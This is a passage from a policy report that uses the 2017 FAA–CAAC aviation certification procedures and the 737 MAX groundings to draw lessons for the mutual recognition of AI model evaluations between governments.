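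Requiring evidence in both directions makes it hard for either regulator to lengthen its list out of resentment. But the first lists did not have to meet this standard, because inexperience was enough to justify an entry. Evidence also accumulates only if applications arrive, so a regulator that never examines a Chinese helicopter will never record a trend in the CAAC's helicopter findings.

This seems to have happened with engines and propellers. Chinese manufacturers became eligible to submit both in 2017. In July 2024, the FAA's *Validation of Civil Aviation Authority of China (CAAC) Engine & Propeller Products* still described its lists of rule differences for them as "To be developed upon first application." This suggests that the FAA had not yet received an application, or at least that none had advanced far enough for it to compare the rules.

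The same mechanism might work faster for model evaluations, because developers release frontier models every few months, while airliner projects come years apart. Two evaluators could build up a record of agreement and disagreement fairly quickly if each repeated some of the other's tests and both counted the results honestly.

### What the FAA put on its list

The FAA's *Areas for Further Technical Confidence Building* (2017) is dated November 30, about six weeks after the procedures took effect. Its four pages go through Chinese products by type, and one entry applies to all of them. Under that entry, any technology is open to review if it is new to the FAA as a whole, not just to the engineers on a particular team.

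For transport aircraft, the list covers most of Part 25, the American standard for large airliners, and all of Part 26, which deals with continued airworthiness and safety improvements. From Part 25, the FAA listed every section on flight characteristics and every section on electrical wiring. It left out seven sections on engines, five on equipment, three on operating limits and 24 on design and construction, and listed the rest of those subparts.

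The FAA took the opposite approach only for structures, where it named the 11 sections it wanted to check. These include the rules on fatigue, lightning and emergency landings. The FAA was willing to rely on the CAAC for the rest of the subpart, which includes many of the basic calculations of the loads an airframe must bear.

The 24 exceptions in design and construction mostly concern the cabin, such as emergency exits, exit lighting, passenger signs, seats and the fire resistance of interior materials. They also include the general rule on flight controls and the rule on flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can break up an aircraft in flight. The FAA gave no reasons for its choices, but it evidently considered more than how deadly an error would be. Its specialists had recently watched the CAAC certify the ARJ21 and may have formed a view of which subjects the CAAC was stronger in,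 but this is a guess.

The FAA's list for small airplanes (Part 23) was narrower. It covered every supplemental certificate and all jets and aerobatic airplanes, but only particular subjects for other small airplanes, including composite materials in the main structure, flight into icing, automatic landing and fly-by-wire controls. Many of these would not apply to a conventional propeller airplane with a metal airframe. The FAA had already validated three versions of the Y-12 in this class, so the list is narrower, as would be expected if experience reduces checking.

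For helicopters, balloons, engines, propellers and special classes such as drones and airships, the FAA listed no specific subjects. It said it would carry out a full technical validation of the first Chinese application in each class and then list the subjects that needed more work.

The CAAC has a corresponding list for American products, which appears next to the FAA's own in the FAA's index. The FAA (2018) expected the two lists to differ because the regulators apply the same risk-based process to different experience. It said companies preparing an application could get these lists on request, but published the lists of rule differences and special emphasis items on its website.

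The rules for making entries suggest that the CAAC's list is the shorter one, at least for airliners. Chinese project teams had been reviewing new American types under the earlier agreement, so the CAAC could hardly claim a lack of validation experience with Boeing. It would have needed objective evidence of gaps in the FAA's findings, which it could have found. Even so, the rules favor the regulator whose country has exported more aircraft, because the other regulator has had more chances to check its work.

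### The same modification in both directions

Suppose an American company designs new wall panels for the cabin of the Boeing 737, a type that the FAA has certified and the CAAC has validated. The FAA grants a supplemental certificate, and the company wants to sell the panels to Chinese airlines. The material is familiar, the panels need no exemption, and the CAAC's lists include none of the relevant rules, so no safety element applies.

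Under the FAA's *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Supplemental Type Certificate (STC)*, updated in January 2025, the company fills in the CAAC's application form and sends it to the FAA with the supporting data. The FAA checks that the modification falls within the procedures, has an American certificate or an application for one, and does not qualify for acceptance. It then forwards the package to the CAAC.

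The CAAC confirms receipt within 10 working days and agrees within 30 that the validation should be streamlined. It tells the company the fee, and after payment it has 35 working days to issue its own supplemental certificate. If the package is complete on arrival and the company pays at once, the time limits total at most 65 working days, or 13 weeks. The CAAC acts on the FAA's statement that the panels comply with Chinese rules, and its engineers don't have to read any test reports.

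The process would have been shorter still if Boeing, the design approval holder, had made the same change itself. The change would have qualified for acceptance, with no application to the CAAC, as long as it required no new or revised certificate.

Suppose a Chinese company designs identical panels for the same aircraft, obtains a supplemental certificate from the CAAC and wants to sell them to American customers. The CAAC forwards the application to the FAA. On the FAA's list, the entry for supplemental certificates on transport aircraft (3.3.1) reads "All sections," so the confidence-building element applies whatever the panels are made of and rules out streamlined validation. The FAA would carry out at least a limited technical validation, and could carry out a full one if the CAAC had never submitted a transport aircraft project before.

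FAA engineers would meet the company, draw up a work plan and perhaps ask for the fire test reports. They would have no deadline. The list gives them a reason to look but does not require them to, and they might decide that one test report was enough. Once they were satisfied, the CAAC would certify that the panels met American rules, and the FAA would issue its certificate.

The FAA's willingness to rely on the CAAC also depended on the kind of project, as well as the subject. The American rule on the fire resistance of cabin interiors (§ 25.853) is one of the 24 exceptions that apply when the CAAC certifies a whole airliner. In 2017, therefore, the FAA was more willing to rely on the CAAC for the wall panels of an entire Comac jet than for replacement panels in a Boeing. One possible reason is that a company modifying another manufacturer's aircraft may lack the original design data, and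 its regulator did not certify the original design.

The rules for grading a validation (3.4.2) are the same for Chinese and American companies. The two cases differ only because of the FAA's four-page list, which the FAA could revise without renegotiating the agreement.

### Tests that still need a witness

Each regulator makes its own findings on noise and exhaust emissions instead of relying on the other's. The FAA bases its findings on tests that its staff have witnessed and that follow plans it has approved (3.5.5.10). A Chinese manufacturer seeking an American type certificate must submit its noise test plan at least 90 days before testing begins and get the FAA's advance approval for any alternative method of measuring or analyzing the results. After the test, the FAA reviews and approves the report. The CAAC applies the same rules to American manufacturers.

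The FAA may accept a Chinese finding that a wing will not break, but its own staff must witness the noise tests. The reason appears to be legal. The procedures describe a witnessed test as the basis on which the FAA "is authorized" to make noise findings, and the two regulators agreed to apply the procedures in keeping with their domestic laws (1.7.3). Agencies cannot waive a legal requirement by agreement unless they have the power to waive it. Two governments that wanted to recognize each other's AI model evaluations would first have to check their own laws for similar limits.

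Each regulator also assesses for itself how an imported aircraft will operate. Its Aircraft Evaluation Group, made up of operations and maintenance specialists, reviews pilot training, scheduled maintenance and the list of equipment that may be out of order when an aircraft departs (3.5.5.9). The regulator can issue a type certificate before this review is complete, but the review must be complete before it issues the first standard airworthiness certificate for an individual aircraft.

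Section VIII covers technical assistance, in which one regulator carries out a task in its own country on the other's behalf. Suppose a supplier in Xi'an builds and load-tests a cargo door for an American manufacturer. The FAA can send the CAAC a written request giving the place, time and nature of the test, with an approved test plan at least two weeks ahead (8.2.5). CAAC inspectors check that the door matches the drawings, watch the test and send back a report confirming the result. The FAA can also ask them to decide whether the door complies with the American rule (8.3.1).

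These requests must come from a regulator. Neither regulator will respond to a manufacturer's request unless both have agreed on a procedure for it (8.2.2), which prevents a company from choosing a sympathetic witness. Assistance is voluntary and depends on resources, and the requesting regulator remains legally responsible for the approval (8.1). The witnessing regulator may delegate the task to an authorized person outside the agency (8.2.4). If the CAAC did so, the FAA would be relying on someone it had not chosen and might never have met.

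Under this arrangement, the FAA still decides which test it needs and supplies the plan, and the CAAC confirms that the test followed the plan and reports what happened. This differs from both joint testing and recognizing a finished finding. The FAA must trust the CAAC's inspectors to be honest and attentive, but it needs much less confidence in their judgment about the design.

The regulators agreed to audit a sample of past approvals and findings as a check on approvals that nobody reviewed beforehand. These are mostly desk audits, with visits if the results suggest a problem (1.6.2.1). The regulators share what they find and agree on corrections at regular meetings. Auditing a sample takes far less work than reviewing every application, and it gives the certificating authority a reason to be careful even when it expects no questions about a particular project.

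### What happens to company data

Manufacturers tend to send more data abroad at each higher grade of review. A streamlined application includes a list of drawings, a compliance checklist and the approved manuals (3.5.1.2). In a technical validation, the foreign regulator may also ask for the test reports and analyses behind them. Recognition therefore saves a company time and helps protect its secrets.

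Data sent across the border remain the intellectual property of the company that submitted them. Neither regulator may copy them, release them or show them to anyone except an FAA or CAAC employee without the company's written consent (8.7). A regulator must request that consent through the authority in the company's own country. Companies send proprietary electronic files directly to the foreign regulator, under their own regulator's guidance (3.1.7).

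Public records laws complicate this protection. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, the FAA must disclose any record it holds unless an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. If someone requests a Chinese company's data, the FAA asks the CAAC to help it contact the company, so that the company can argue for the exemption. The CAAC has a matching duty towards American companies under China's rules on public information. Chinese rules bar it from disclosing trade secrets without the owner's consent, unless it considers that withholding them could have a major impact on the public interest (8.8.3).

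Section VIII sets no penalty for a leak and gives neither regulator a way to inspect how the other stores its files. More fundamentally, its safeguards protect a company from its competitors and the public, but assume that employees of the foreign government may see the data. That assumption suits test reports on a cargo door much better than it would suit the weights of a frontier model, or tasks for measuring whether a model can attack a power grid.

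### How acceptance widened with Singapore

The FAA's arrangement with Singapore shows how the agency's reliance on another regulator can grow. The FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore (CAAS) first signed implementation procedures in 2007 and signed an enhanced version on September 23, 2025, which the FAA announced in *The Federal Aviation Administration and the Civil Aviation Authority of Singapore Enhance Global Safety Collaboration* (2025). Under the new version, the FAA recognizes Singaporean approvals of minor aircraft modifications, all aircraft repairs and minor changes to equipment designs. The new version also simplifies validation for certain other modifications.

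China obtained much of this at the start, but its terms are narrow. The 2017 Procedures provide for acceptance of minor design changes, repair data and minor equipment changes. Minor design changes qualify when the holder of the design approval makes them, and repair data qualify only if the approving regulator is acting on behalf of the country of design (3.3.1 and 3.3.3.1). Repair data from a Chinese workshop for a Boeing would not normally qualify, since the country of design is the United States.

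Singapore has no airliner manufacturer, and its companies mostly maintain and modify foreign-made aircraft. The head of the CAAS said the wider recognition would help Singaporean companies that need American approval or whose customers need it. Acceptance of "all" repairs therefore probably covers repairs to American and European designs, which would be a larger concession than the one China received.

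The FAA extended its recognition after a joint review with the CAAS that included visits to aviation and aerospace companies in Singapore. The announcement does not include the review's findings, so readers cannot tell how many gaps the FAA found or how many it would have tolerated. But the FAA clearly looked at the companies whose work the CAAS had been approving, rather than only counting results from individual validations. The new recognition starts with low-risk work and came 18 years after the two regulators first signed an agreement.

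## What happens when an accepted aircraft proves unsafe

Most of the checks in the 2017 Procedures come before the importing regulator approves an aircraft. An airliner may then fly for decades, and some flaws are found only in service. Section IV of the procedures sets out the two regulators' obligations to each other during that time. The crash of a newly delivered Boeing 737 MAX off Indonesia in October 2018, about a year after the procedures took effect, severely tested those obligations.

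### Duties after approval

The regulator of the country of design takes the lead on safety problems that arise in service. When it orders a correction, the other regulator will "review and normally accept" that correction when issuing its own order (4.1.1).

Suppose mechanics at a Chinese airline find a cracked fitting in the tail of a 737. If the CAAC believes the crack points to a danger, it tells the FAA (4.2.2.1), which must investigate any suspected unsafe condition (4.2.1). If the FAA finds that the danger exists and is likely to appear in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. It sends the CAAC a copy on publication and makes sure the CAAC gets repair instructions, information on spare parts and an estimate of the labor and cost (4.3.1). In an emergency it must notify the CAAC immediately (4.3.1.5). The CAAC must then decide "quickly" whether to issue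 a similar directive for Chinese aircraft (4.3.3).

The CAAC may also request design data and findings of compliance from the FAA when it needs them to resolve a safety concern (4.1.6). Once it has told the FAA that it is investigating an accident, it may go directly to Boeing for information (4.2.3). This is wider access than the regulators get in a limited validation, before anything has gone wrong.

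A regulator that sees a danger in the other country's product, where the other regulator sees none, "should consult" before issuing a directive alone (4.3.2). But the importing regulator "retains sole Authority for decisions on final actions" on aircraft under its jurisdiction (4.1.2). The CAAC therefore accepts the FAA's finding that a Boeing complies with Chinese rules as its own, but decides for itself whether the aircraft is still safe to fly.

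The regulators also agreed to evaluate each other's standards, working practices and technical competence periodically (1.6.1). They audit a sample of past approvals, check a sample of production systems and share information on quality management (1.6.2). They set no interval for any of this, left the methods for later agreement, and planned management meetings only "as necessary" (1.5). If one regulator reports a major change to its rules, structure or delegation, the other may ask for a meeting to decide whether to amend the procedures (1.4.2).

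### Two crashes and two groundings

The 737 MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its flight control computer ran the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

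The CAAC explained the cause in the directive that later cleared the aircraft, *Corrective actions of Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) unsafe condition* (2021). In both accidents, a single false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, repeatedly set off MCAS, which pushed the nose down each time. Several alerts distracted the crews, who could not identify the fault and lost control.

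After the first crash, the regulators acted much as Section IV sets out. The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7 that gave pilots a procedure for stopping the unwanted nose-down movement. The CAAC issued one directive two days later and another in December, both changing the flight manual. It also inspected airlines and asked them to give pilots and maintenance crews extra training, as Goh reported for Reuters in March 2019.

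The CAAC had apparently adopted the American remedy, including its weakness of relying on pilots to recognize the fault and respond correctly. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA set up after the crashes, describes an earlier failure of this kind. After a 2005 accident, the FAA ordered 737 crews to put on oxygen masks whenever a cabin altitude warning sounded. An FAA inspector later flew with a crew that heard the warning and did not put on their masks.

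On March 11, 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the CAAC told Chinese airlines to stop flying the MAX. By Goh's count, those airlines had 97 of the world's 371 MAXs, more than any other country's airlines. The CAAC said it acted because both crashes involved newly delivered aircraft and happened during takeoff. Its deputy head, Li Jian, added that the agency was concerned about technical issues raised by the Lion Air investigation and doubted whether pilots had the courage or ability to fly the aircraft.

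On the same day, the FAA sent foreign regulators its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019). The agency acknowledged that people were comparing the two accidents but said it had received no data on which to draw conclusions or act. It expected to make changes to MCAS mandatory by April. The European Union and other authorities soon grounded the aircraft, while the FAA repeated that it saw no safety issue, according to Fortune (2019).

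The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13. In a second notification (2019), it explained that new information from the investigations that day indicated some similarities between the accidents. President Trump announced the order himself, reversing the FAA's earlier support for the aircraft (Reints, 2019, *Trump Grounds All U.S. Boeing 737 Max Planes*).

The two regulators gave nearly the same reason for grounding the aircraft, two days apart, but differed on what to do while the evidence was incomplete. The CAAC stopped flights on the basis of an apparent resemblance, while the FAA let them continue until it had data. Both positions were compatible with the procedures, which define the conditions for a directive but not how much evidence a regulator needs. Governments that accepted each other's evaluations of AI models could disagree in the same way over an early report that a model had behaved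 dangerously.

The CAAC may not have consulted the FAA before acting. According to the Oman Observer's *China orders airlines to suspend use of Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft*, the CAAC said it would contact Boeing and the FAA before telling airlines when they could resume flying. Even a failure to consult beforehand would be hard to call a breach, because the consultation clause uses "should" and concerns airworthiness directives, and the CAAC had sole authority over its own fleet.

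Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention creates a larger gap in the duty to share information. It bars participants in an accident investigation from revealing its progress or findings without the consent of the state running it, and the FAA was taking part in the Ethiopian investigation. The FAA could notify the CAAC of its own conclusions immediately but might not be free to send the evidence behind them. The panel observed that regulators outside an investigation depend on the country of design to act in their interest, which applies its own approach to risk.

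When the FAA finds a danger, it calculates the risk to the fleet until airlines correct it and compares that risk with an allowable level. Some panel members recommended that the FAA consider cutting this level to between 10 and 25 percent of its normal value after a catastrophic crash, because a second crash from the same cause does far more damage than the first. This would bring the FAA closer to the CAAC's response in March 2019.

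### What Boeing's delegates had approved

The panel's chair was Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, and its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's. Chinese officials therefore helped to assess how the FAA had certified a Boeing aircraft, about a decade after American specialists began assessing how the CAAC certified the ARJ21.

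The panel met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks examining compliance documents that Boeing held. Its members did not have to agree on the recommendations, so a given recommendation does not necessarily represent the CAAC's view. The FAA also said that it had not set up the panel to inform its decision on returning the MAX to service.

Much of the case concerns delegation. The FAA had authorized a unit inside Boeing to approve parts of the design and make findings of compliance on its behalf. A small FAA office supervised that unit and made the remaining findings. The panel concluded that the office may have had too few specialists, and that some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical aspects of the MAX. The office had delegated a high percentage of the findings, which the panel considered acceptable in principle if the FAA stayed closely involved. But the FAA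 did not know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. The panel also heard of signs that Boeing's delegates had worked under "undue pressures."

MCAS had changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds, and it grew from what Hart called "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive" one. Boeing did not update all of the certification documents to match. In early 2016, information about MCAS also disappeared from the draft manual for flight crews, with no formal process for specialists to reach agreement. As a result, the FAA board that assesses pilot training did not fully understand what MCAS did. Similarly, if a developer trained a frontier model further after an evaluation, the finding would describe an earlier version of the model.

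These failures are directly relevant to paragraph 1.3.3 of the 2017 Procedures, which extends recognition to findings by the FAA's delegates, such as Boeing's engineers. A regulator that relies on another's findings is also exposed to whatever the other missed. The CAAC could not have solved the problem with MCAS by asking the FAA more questions, because the FAA did not have the full picture either.

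The safeguards in the procedures would probably not have exposed the overstretched supervisory office or the pressure on company engineers. The duty to report changes in delegation (1.4.1.5) would not necessarily cover either problem. Both would also be hard to find in a desk audit of a few approvals, since the panel found that the MCAS safety analysis was scattered over several documents and hard to assess even with access to Boeing's files.

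The MAX is weaker evidence against the grades of review themselves. The FAA certified the first version in March 2017, seven months before the procedures took effect, so the CAAC probably began its own engineering review under the older arrangement. Chinese airlines went on to fly the aircraft, so if the CAAC did conduct that review, it did not catch the flaw either.

Another problem would have remained even if every delegate had worked carefully. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would immediately relieve heavy control forces. The panel noted that this did not account for differences in pilot training between countries. The FAA requires pilots to have 1,500 hours of experience before joining an American airline, while some other regulators require only a commercial license for co-pilots. A finding that is reasonable in the certifying country can therefore be unsafe for another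 country to accept, unless the certifying regulator also tests its assumptions against conditions abroad.

The 737 MAX case reduced other regulators' willingness to rely on the FAA. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's report a blow to the agency's long-standing primacy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) carried out its own extended design review, including flight tests, and summarized it in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Goh noted that the CAAC had historically followed the FAA's lead. By 2021, the South China Morning Post's *Boeing 737 MAX's return to China remains up in the air* said the Chinese authorities do "not trust traditional certification authorities."

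### What China required

The FAA lifted its grounding order on November 18, 2020, and set out the required design changes in a directive. It informed other regulators through a *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). The CAAC issued the corresponding Chinese directive on December 2, 2021.

The Chinese directive covers only the 737-8, the version involved in both crashes. Before an aircraft could fly again, its airline had to install new software in the flight control computers and cockpit displays and reroute wiring for the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that MCAS moved. The airline then had to test the angle-of-attack sensors and complete a readiness flight. AirInsight reports that the redesigned MCAS uses two angle-of-attack sensors instead of one.

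The directive also rewrote the flight manual's procedures for unreliable airspeed and for a stabilizer that moves on its own. It barred aircraft from taking off with certain equipment not working, such as both autopilots or the light that warns of a speed trim failure.

One simple change was to add colored caps to the circuit breakers for the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A false angle-of-attack reading can keep the shaker going. The revised procedure allows pilots to pull the breaker on the faulty side, which makes a real warning on the other side easier to notice.

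China added almost nothing of its own to the other regulators' requirements. Chen and Broderick, in *China Green-Lights Boeing 737 MAX Modifications*, found that the CAAC required essentially the same measures as the FAA, plus one that Europe and Canada had also imposed. The extra measure was probably the colored caps, since the UK CAA's *Airworthiness Directive G-2021-0001 R1* (2021), which Britain coordinated with EASA, also requires airlines to install buttons.

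The CAAC based its requirements on Boeing's service bulletins, nearly all of them from 2020, and gave airlines credit for some work they had already done under earlier versions. It also said that it had reviewed the changes itself and considered them adequate, so it accepted the American solution without substituting the FAA's finding for its own.

### Caution or leverage

China Southern returned the MAX to passenger service in China on January 13, 2023, 13 months after the directive, with a flight from Guangzhou to Zhengzhou. By then the aircraft had been flying again in the United States for about two years, and China was the last major market to resume, according to Shine's *Boeing 737 MAX makes first passenger flight in China since March 2019*.

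The CAAC's stated position on the 737 Max was consistent and cautious. In October 2020, before the FAA cleared the aircraft, CAAC head Feng Zhenglin said that regulators had to approve the design changes, pilots had to be fully trained, and the investigations into both crashes had to reach a clear outcome. FlightGlobal reported that the CAAC repeated these three conditions the day after the FAA's decision and said it had no timetable. In March 2021, CAAC deputy head Dong Zhiyi said Boeing had not yet fully resolved China's major safety concerns, according to the Global Times' *CAAC hasn't started re-certifying Boeing 737 Max* (2021). The week before, the US Transportation Department's inspector general had faulted "weaknesses" in the FAA's certification and said much work remained.

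The pandemic also slowed the work. People familiar with the talks told Reuters in 2021 that Boeing engineers had gone to China in 2020 to answer the CAAC's questions. Boeing then invited Chinese officials to watch test flights in Seattle, but the CAAC declined while infections were high in the United States. The two sides discussed holding flights in China instead, but none had taken place six months later.

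Those who suspected political motives pointed to the wider US–China dispute. The South China Morning Post's *China, US trade tensions threaten Boeing 737 MAX comeback* reported a warning from Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, that the trade deadlock threatened the MAX's return. AirInsight argued that delaying the MAX would be Beijing's easiest way to retaliate if Washington cut Comac off from American suppliers. Much of this evidence comes from Boeing, which had a commercial interest in blaming politics, or from commentators without access to the CAAC's deliberations. Sources familiar with the discussions told the South China Morning Post that there were both regulatory and political obstacles.

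The evidence that the CAAC acted out of caution is strongest for the grounding itself. The FAA grounded the aircraft within two days for a similar reason, and Li denied any connection with the trade war. American officials were then hoping to conclude a trade deal with China within weeks, so it would have been an odd time for China to start a dispute over Boeing. But the CAAC may also have wanted to assert its independence. Western industry sources told Goh that it had been trying to do so while negotiating recognition with American and European regulators.

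The evidence does not settle the question for the period from November 2020 to December 2021. The CAAC had just learned how little the FAA knew about MCAS, so it had good reason to investigate for itself, even though its review ended with the same fixes. But EASA also did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. The newest document in the Chinese directive's list of references dates from April 2021, nearly eight months before the CAAC issued the directive. AirInsight reports that the MAX test campaign in China included only one flight off the coast near Shanghai. The CAAC's work alone does not obviously explain the delay of about a year, although the pandemic might.

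The political explanation is most plausible after December 2021, because by then the CAAC had found the fix adequate. Global Times wrote that no airworthiness obstacle remained. Yicai Global's *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive* stressed that the CAAC had not yet approved a return to service and that airlines had to modify aircraft and train pilots first. The South China Morning Post reported that the CAAC's airworthiness chief, Yang Zhenmei, still expected flights to resume by the end of 2021 or early 2022, about a year before they did.

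Technical work does not readily explain the delay that followed. The two aircraft that reopened the service had been making test flights throughout 2022, according to flight-tracking data cited by ch-aviation. Freed records in a Reuters timeline that a Mongolian airline flew a MAX into Guangzhou on October 19, 2022, three weeks after the CAAC certified the C919, Comac's rival to the MAX. China Southern scheduled its own MAX flights for October 30 and canceled them that day. By then, Boeing's leaders had begun to expect a long exclusion from China, The Air Current reported in *Boeing postures for a long freeze inside China* (2022).

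None of this proves that anyone in Beijing ordered the delay. Chinese pandemic restrictions lasted through most of 2022 and reduced airlines' need for extra aircraft, and meeting the condition about the crash investigations depended partly on Ethiopian officials. But the CAAC did not publicly name any remaining technical objection after its directive. Politics probably prolonged the second year of waiting, and either caution or politics could explain much of the first.

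The 2017 Procedures offered the FAA little basis for a complaint either way. The promise to respond "quickly" to the other regulator's directive (4.3.3) has no time limit and seems to have been meant for new restrictions, not the lifting of old ones. The regulators promised to "strive to resolve differences," but paragraph 4.1.2 grants sole authority without requiring a regulator to publish its reasons for keeping an aircraft grounded. The clause that let the CAAC protect passengers in March 2019, before the FAA was ready to act, would also have let it keep an aircraft grounded for reasons unrelated to safety.

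## How the arrangement fared as relations worsened

While Chinese airlines waited to fly the 737 MAX again, relations between the two governments worsened over trade, technology and security. The agreement survived, and technical contact between the FAA and the CAAC continued in some form, mostly out of public view. Both sides had hoped the agreement would lead to approvals, but by late 2026 the FAA had apparently not approved any Chinese-designed jet, and Comac seems never to have asked it to approve the C919, the airliner it built to compete with the 737.

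### Sixty days' notice

Either government can end the 2005 Agreement with only 60 days' written notice (Article V), and doing so also ends the 2017 Procedures. The regulators can end just the Procedures on the same notice (1.12.2). Neither clause requires a reason, and the duty to consult under Article IV covers only disagreements about what the text means.

Paragraph 1.12.2 of the 2017 Procedures protects work the regulators have already done. If the FAA gave notice on March 1, the Procedures would lapse on April 30. A CAAC approval of an American cabin modification issued in February would remain valid, but a company whose application was still pending in May would lose the rules governing its application. Article V of the 2005 Agreement contains no similar protection, though existing approvals would probably survive anyway, because each regulator issues them in its own name and under its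 own law.

Without the agreement, Chinese manufacturers could no longer use § 21.29, the American rule under which the FAA may rely on the country of design's certification. American manufacturers would lose the CAAC's promise to accept the FAA's findings, along with the time limits on simple validations. The CAAC would lose its agreed access to the FAA's design data when a Boeing aircraft develops a fault. The United States would still have to monitor the fleet and tell other countries about mandatory corrections, because that duty comes from Annex 8 to the Chicago Convention (FAA 2018).

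Neither government appears to have given notice of termination. The FAA updated its *Country Specific Steps to Obtain China Type Certificate (TC)*, which follows the 2017 Procedures, in January 2025. In February 2026 the FAA's page for exporters still directed companies to the Procedures and to both regulators' lists. The Procedures do not seem to have been revised, as the FAA publishes the original "Revision 0" of 2017, whereas Singapore obtained wider terms in 2025.

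The agreement's survival is weak evidence that it is working well. Terminating it would end the parts a government values along with the parts it dislikes. A regulator that wants to apply pressure can instead leave an application unprocessed or keep an aircraft grounded. It can do either without notice and quickly reverse the decision.

### Contact out of public view

Under the Procedures, the regulators agreed to communicate openly on complex technical issues outside particular projects (1.9.4) and to help each other investigate suspected violations of their rules (1.10). Each may also invite the other to join its rulemaking committees (1.9.2). But they did not agree to publish anything about these contacts, so outsiders can rarely tell whether the meetings and audits take place.

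Most of the contact that became public after 2018 concerned American aircraft. Chinese officials sat on the international panel that examined the MAX in 2019, and Boeing's engineers later traveled to China during the CAAC's own review. Much less became public about Chinese aircraft. When the CAAC certified the C919 in September 2022, the FAA declined to comment and referred questions to the Chinese regulators, according to BNN Bloomberg (2022). The outlet said it was unclear how an American review would proceed, given the tensions and China's failure to return the MAX to service.

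Michael Daniel, a former FAA certification expert, was more positive in the South China Morning Post's *Why China's C919 is years away from flying in the US, Europe*. He said the FAA had been "shadowing the CAAC for years" so that the two could eventually validate each other's type certificates. He thought the pandemic had probably slowed the work, and the newspaper added that nobody had updated the public on its status.

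Daniel's account is hard to reconcile with the earlier history. The FAA's formal shadowing of the ARJ21 ended in 2014 or 2015. The FAA uses shadow certification to decide whether it can enter into an agreement, and by 2022 it had been in one for five years. Daniel may have been using "shadowing" loosely to mean various technical exchanges, or the FAA may have followed the C919 informally. Neither would count as a validation project, which begins with an application.

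The January 2025 update to the FAA's instructions shows that staff were maintaining the route for American products into China. Under it, American applicants may propose "joint validation procedures." But no comparable record shows whether the regulators carried out the sampling audits they promised each other in 2017. If they did, each now has evidence about the other's work that could justify more or less reliance on it. If they did not, the mutual confidence described in the Procedures rests largely on assessments from before 2018. A government deciding whether to copy the arrangement for AI evaluations would have to ask the FAA or the CAAC which is true.

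### An airliner without an American application

The C919 seats up to about 192 passengers and competes with the 737 and the Airbus A320 in the largest part of the airliner market. The aircraft was late, and in December 2021 *China's C919 Airliner* (2021), from the Singapore research school RSIS, described continued technical problems and called it the latest case of an industry that "long overpromised and underdelivered." The CAAC granted the type certificate in September 2022 and approved production that November, according to Fortune (2024). Chinese airlines began flying it in 2023.

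In December 2016 the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) simultaneously issued type certificates for the C919's engine, the LEAP-1C, according to GE Aerospace's *CFM LEAP-1C Integrated Propulsion System Achieves Joint EASA / FAA Certification* (2016). The engine's maker, CFM, is an equal partnership between the American company GE and the French company Safran, so the FAA was not relying on a Chinese finding.

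Comac does not appear to have applied for American approval of the C919 itself. HK01's *挑戰波音空巴 中國商飛C919獲歐洲試飛肯定*, published in January 2026, cites reports of this from several aviation trade outlets. This evidence is secondhand, and neither Comac nor the FAA has confirmed it, but there are no reports of an application.

The FAA cannot approve, refuse or delay validation of an aircraft until the manufacturer applies for it. Anyone who blames the FAA for blocking the C919 therefore has to show that it discouraged Comac from applying, which is harder to prove than a refusal or delay.

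The FAA also appears to have validated no other Chinese-designed jet. The ARJ21, which Comac now sells as the C909, went into service without American approval. As of May 2026, European and other Western carriers still could not fly Comac's aircraft, according to *China stalls Airbus approvals to pressure Europe on homegrown Chinese jets*, a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The Chinese designs that the FAA is known to have approved are versions of the Y-12, a turboprop, and it approved the last of them before the 2017 Procedures took effect.

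China's main gain in 2017 was the right to submit airliners for validation, which it had apparently not used nine years later. Without an airliner under review, the CAAC cannot build the record it needs to shorten the FAA's confidence-building list.

### Parts, licenses and orders

Other parts of the two governments had more power over the C919 than the FAA did. The aircraft depends on Western suppliers, including GE, Safran and Honeywell, for its engines and avionics (flight and navigation electronics). Analysts cited by AviTrader (2022) estimated that China would need at least ten years to produce every part itself. AviTrader argued that this dependence protected Boeing's sales, because Washington would probably restrict those parts if Beijing banned Boeing purchases.

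The US Commerce Department can restrict sales to foreign companies that it identifies as "military end-users." *China's COMAC*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, discussed reports that the department was considering giving Comac and 88 other Chinese firms that designation. Depending on how the department applied the rule, American companies might have been unable to supply Comac, which could have grounded the ARJ21 and interrupted work on the C919. CSIS acknowledged that Comac had military connections but argued that the sanctions were not in America's interest.

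CSIS was describing a proposal, which does not show that the department adopted it. Comac later had the C919 certified and put it into service with American parts, so the supply did not stop at that point.

The dispute reached aircraft and parts directly in 2025. During that spring's tariff fight, Beijing reportedly told its airlines to stop accepting Boeing jets, and Washington suspended some licenses to export engine technology to Comac. Both governments had relaxed these measures by the summer, according to press reports. Neither measure depended on a safety finding or required a change to the 2017 Procedures.

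Comac's deliveries suffered as relations worsened. *Komt concurrent van Airbus en Boeing naar Europa?* (2026), from the Dutch aviation site Up in the Sky, reports that Comac planned to deliver 50 C919s in 2025, raised the target to 75, and delivered 15. *What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*, from the aviation research company CAPA, reports that Comac's deliveries fell by 35 percent in 2026 and attributes the fall to trade tensions that cut access to Western engines and avionics.

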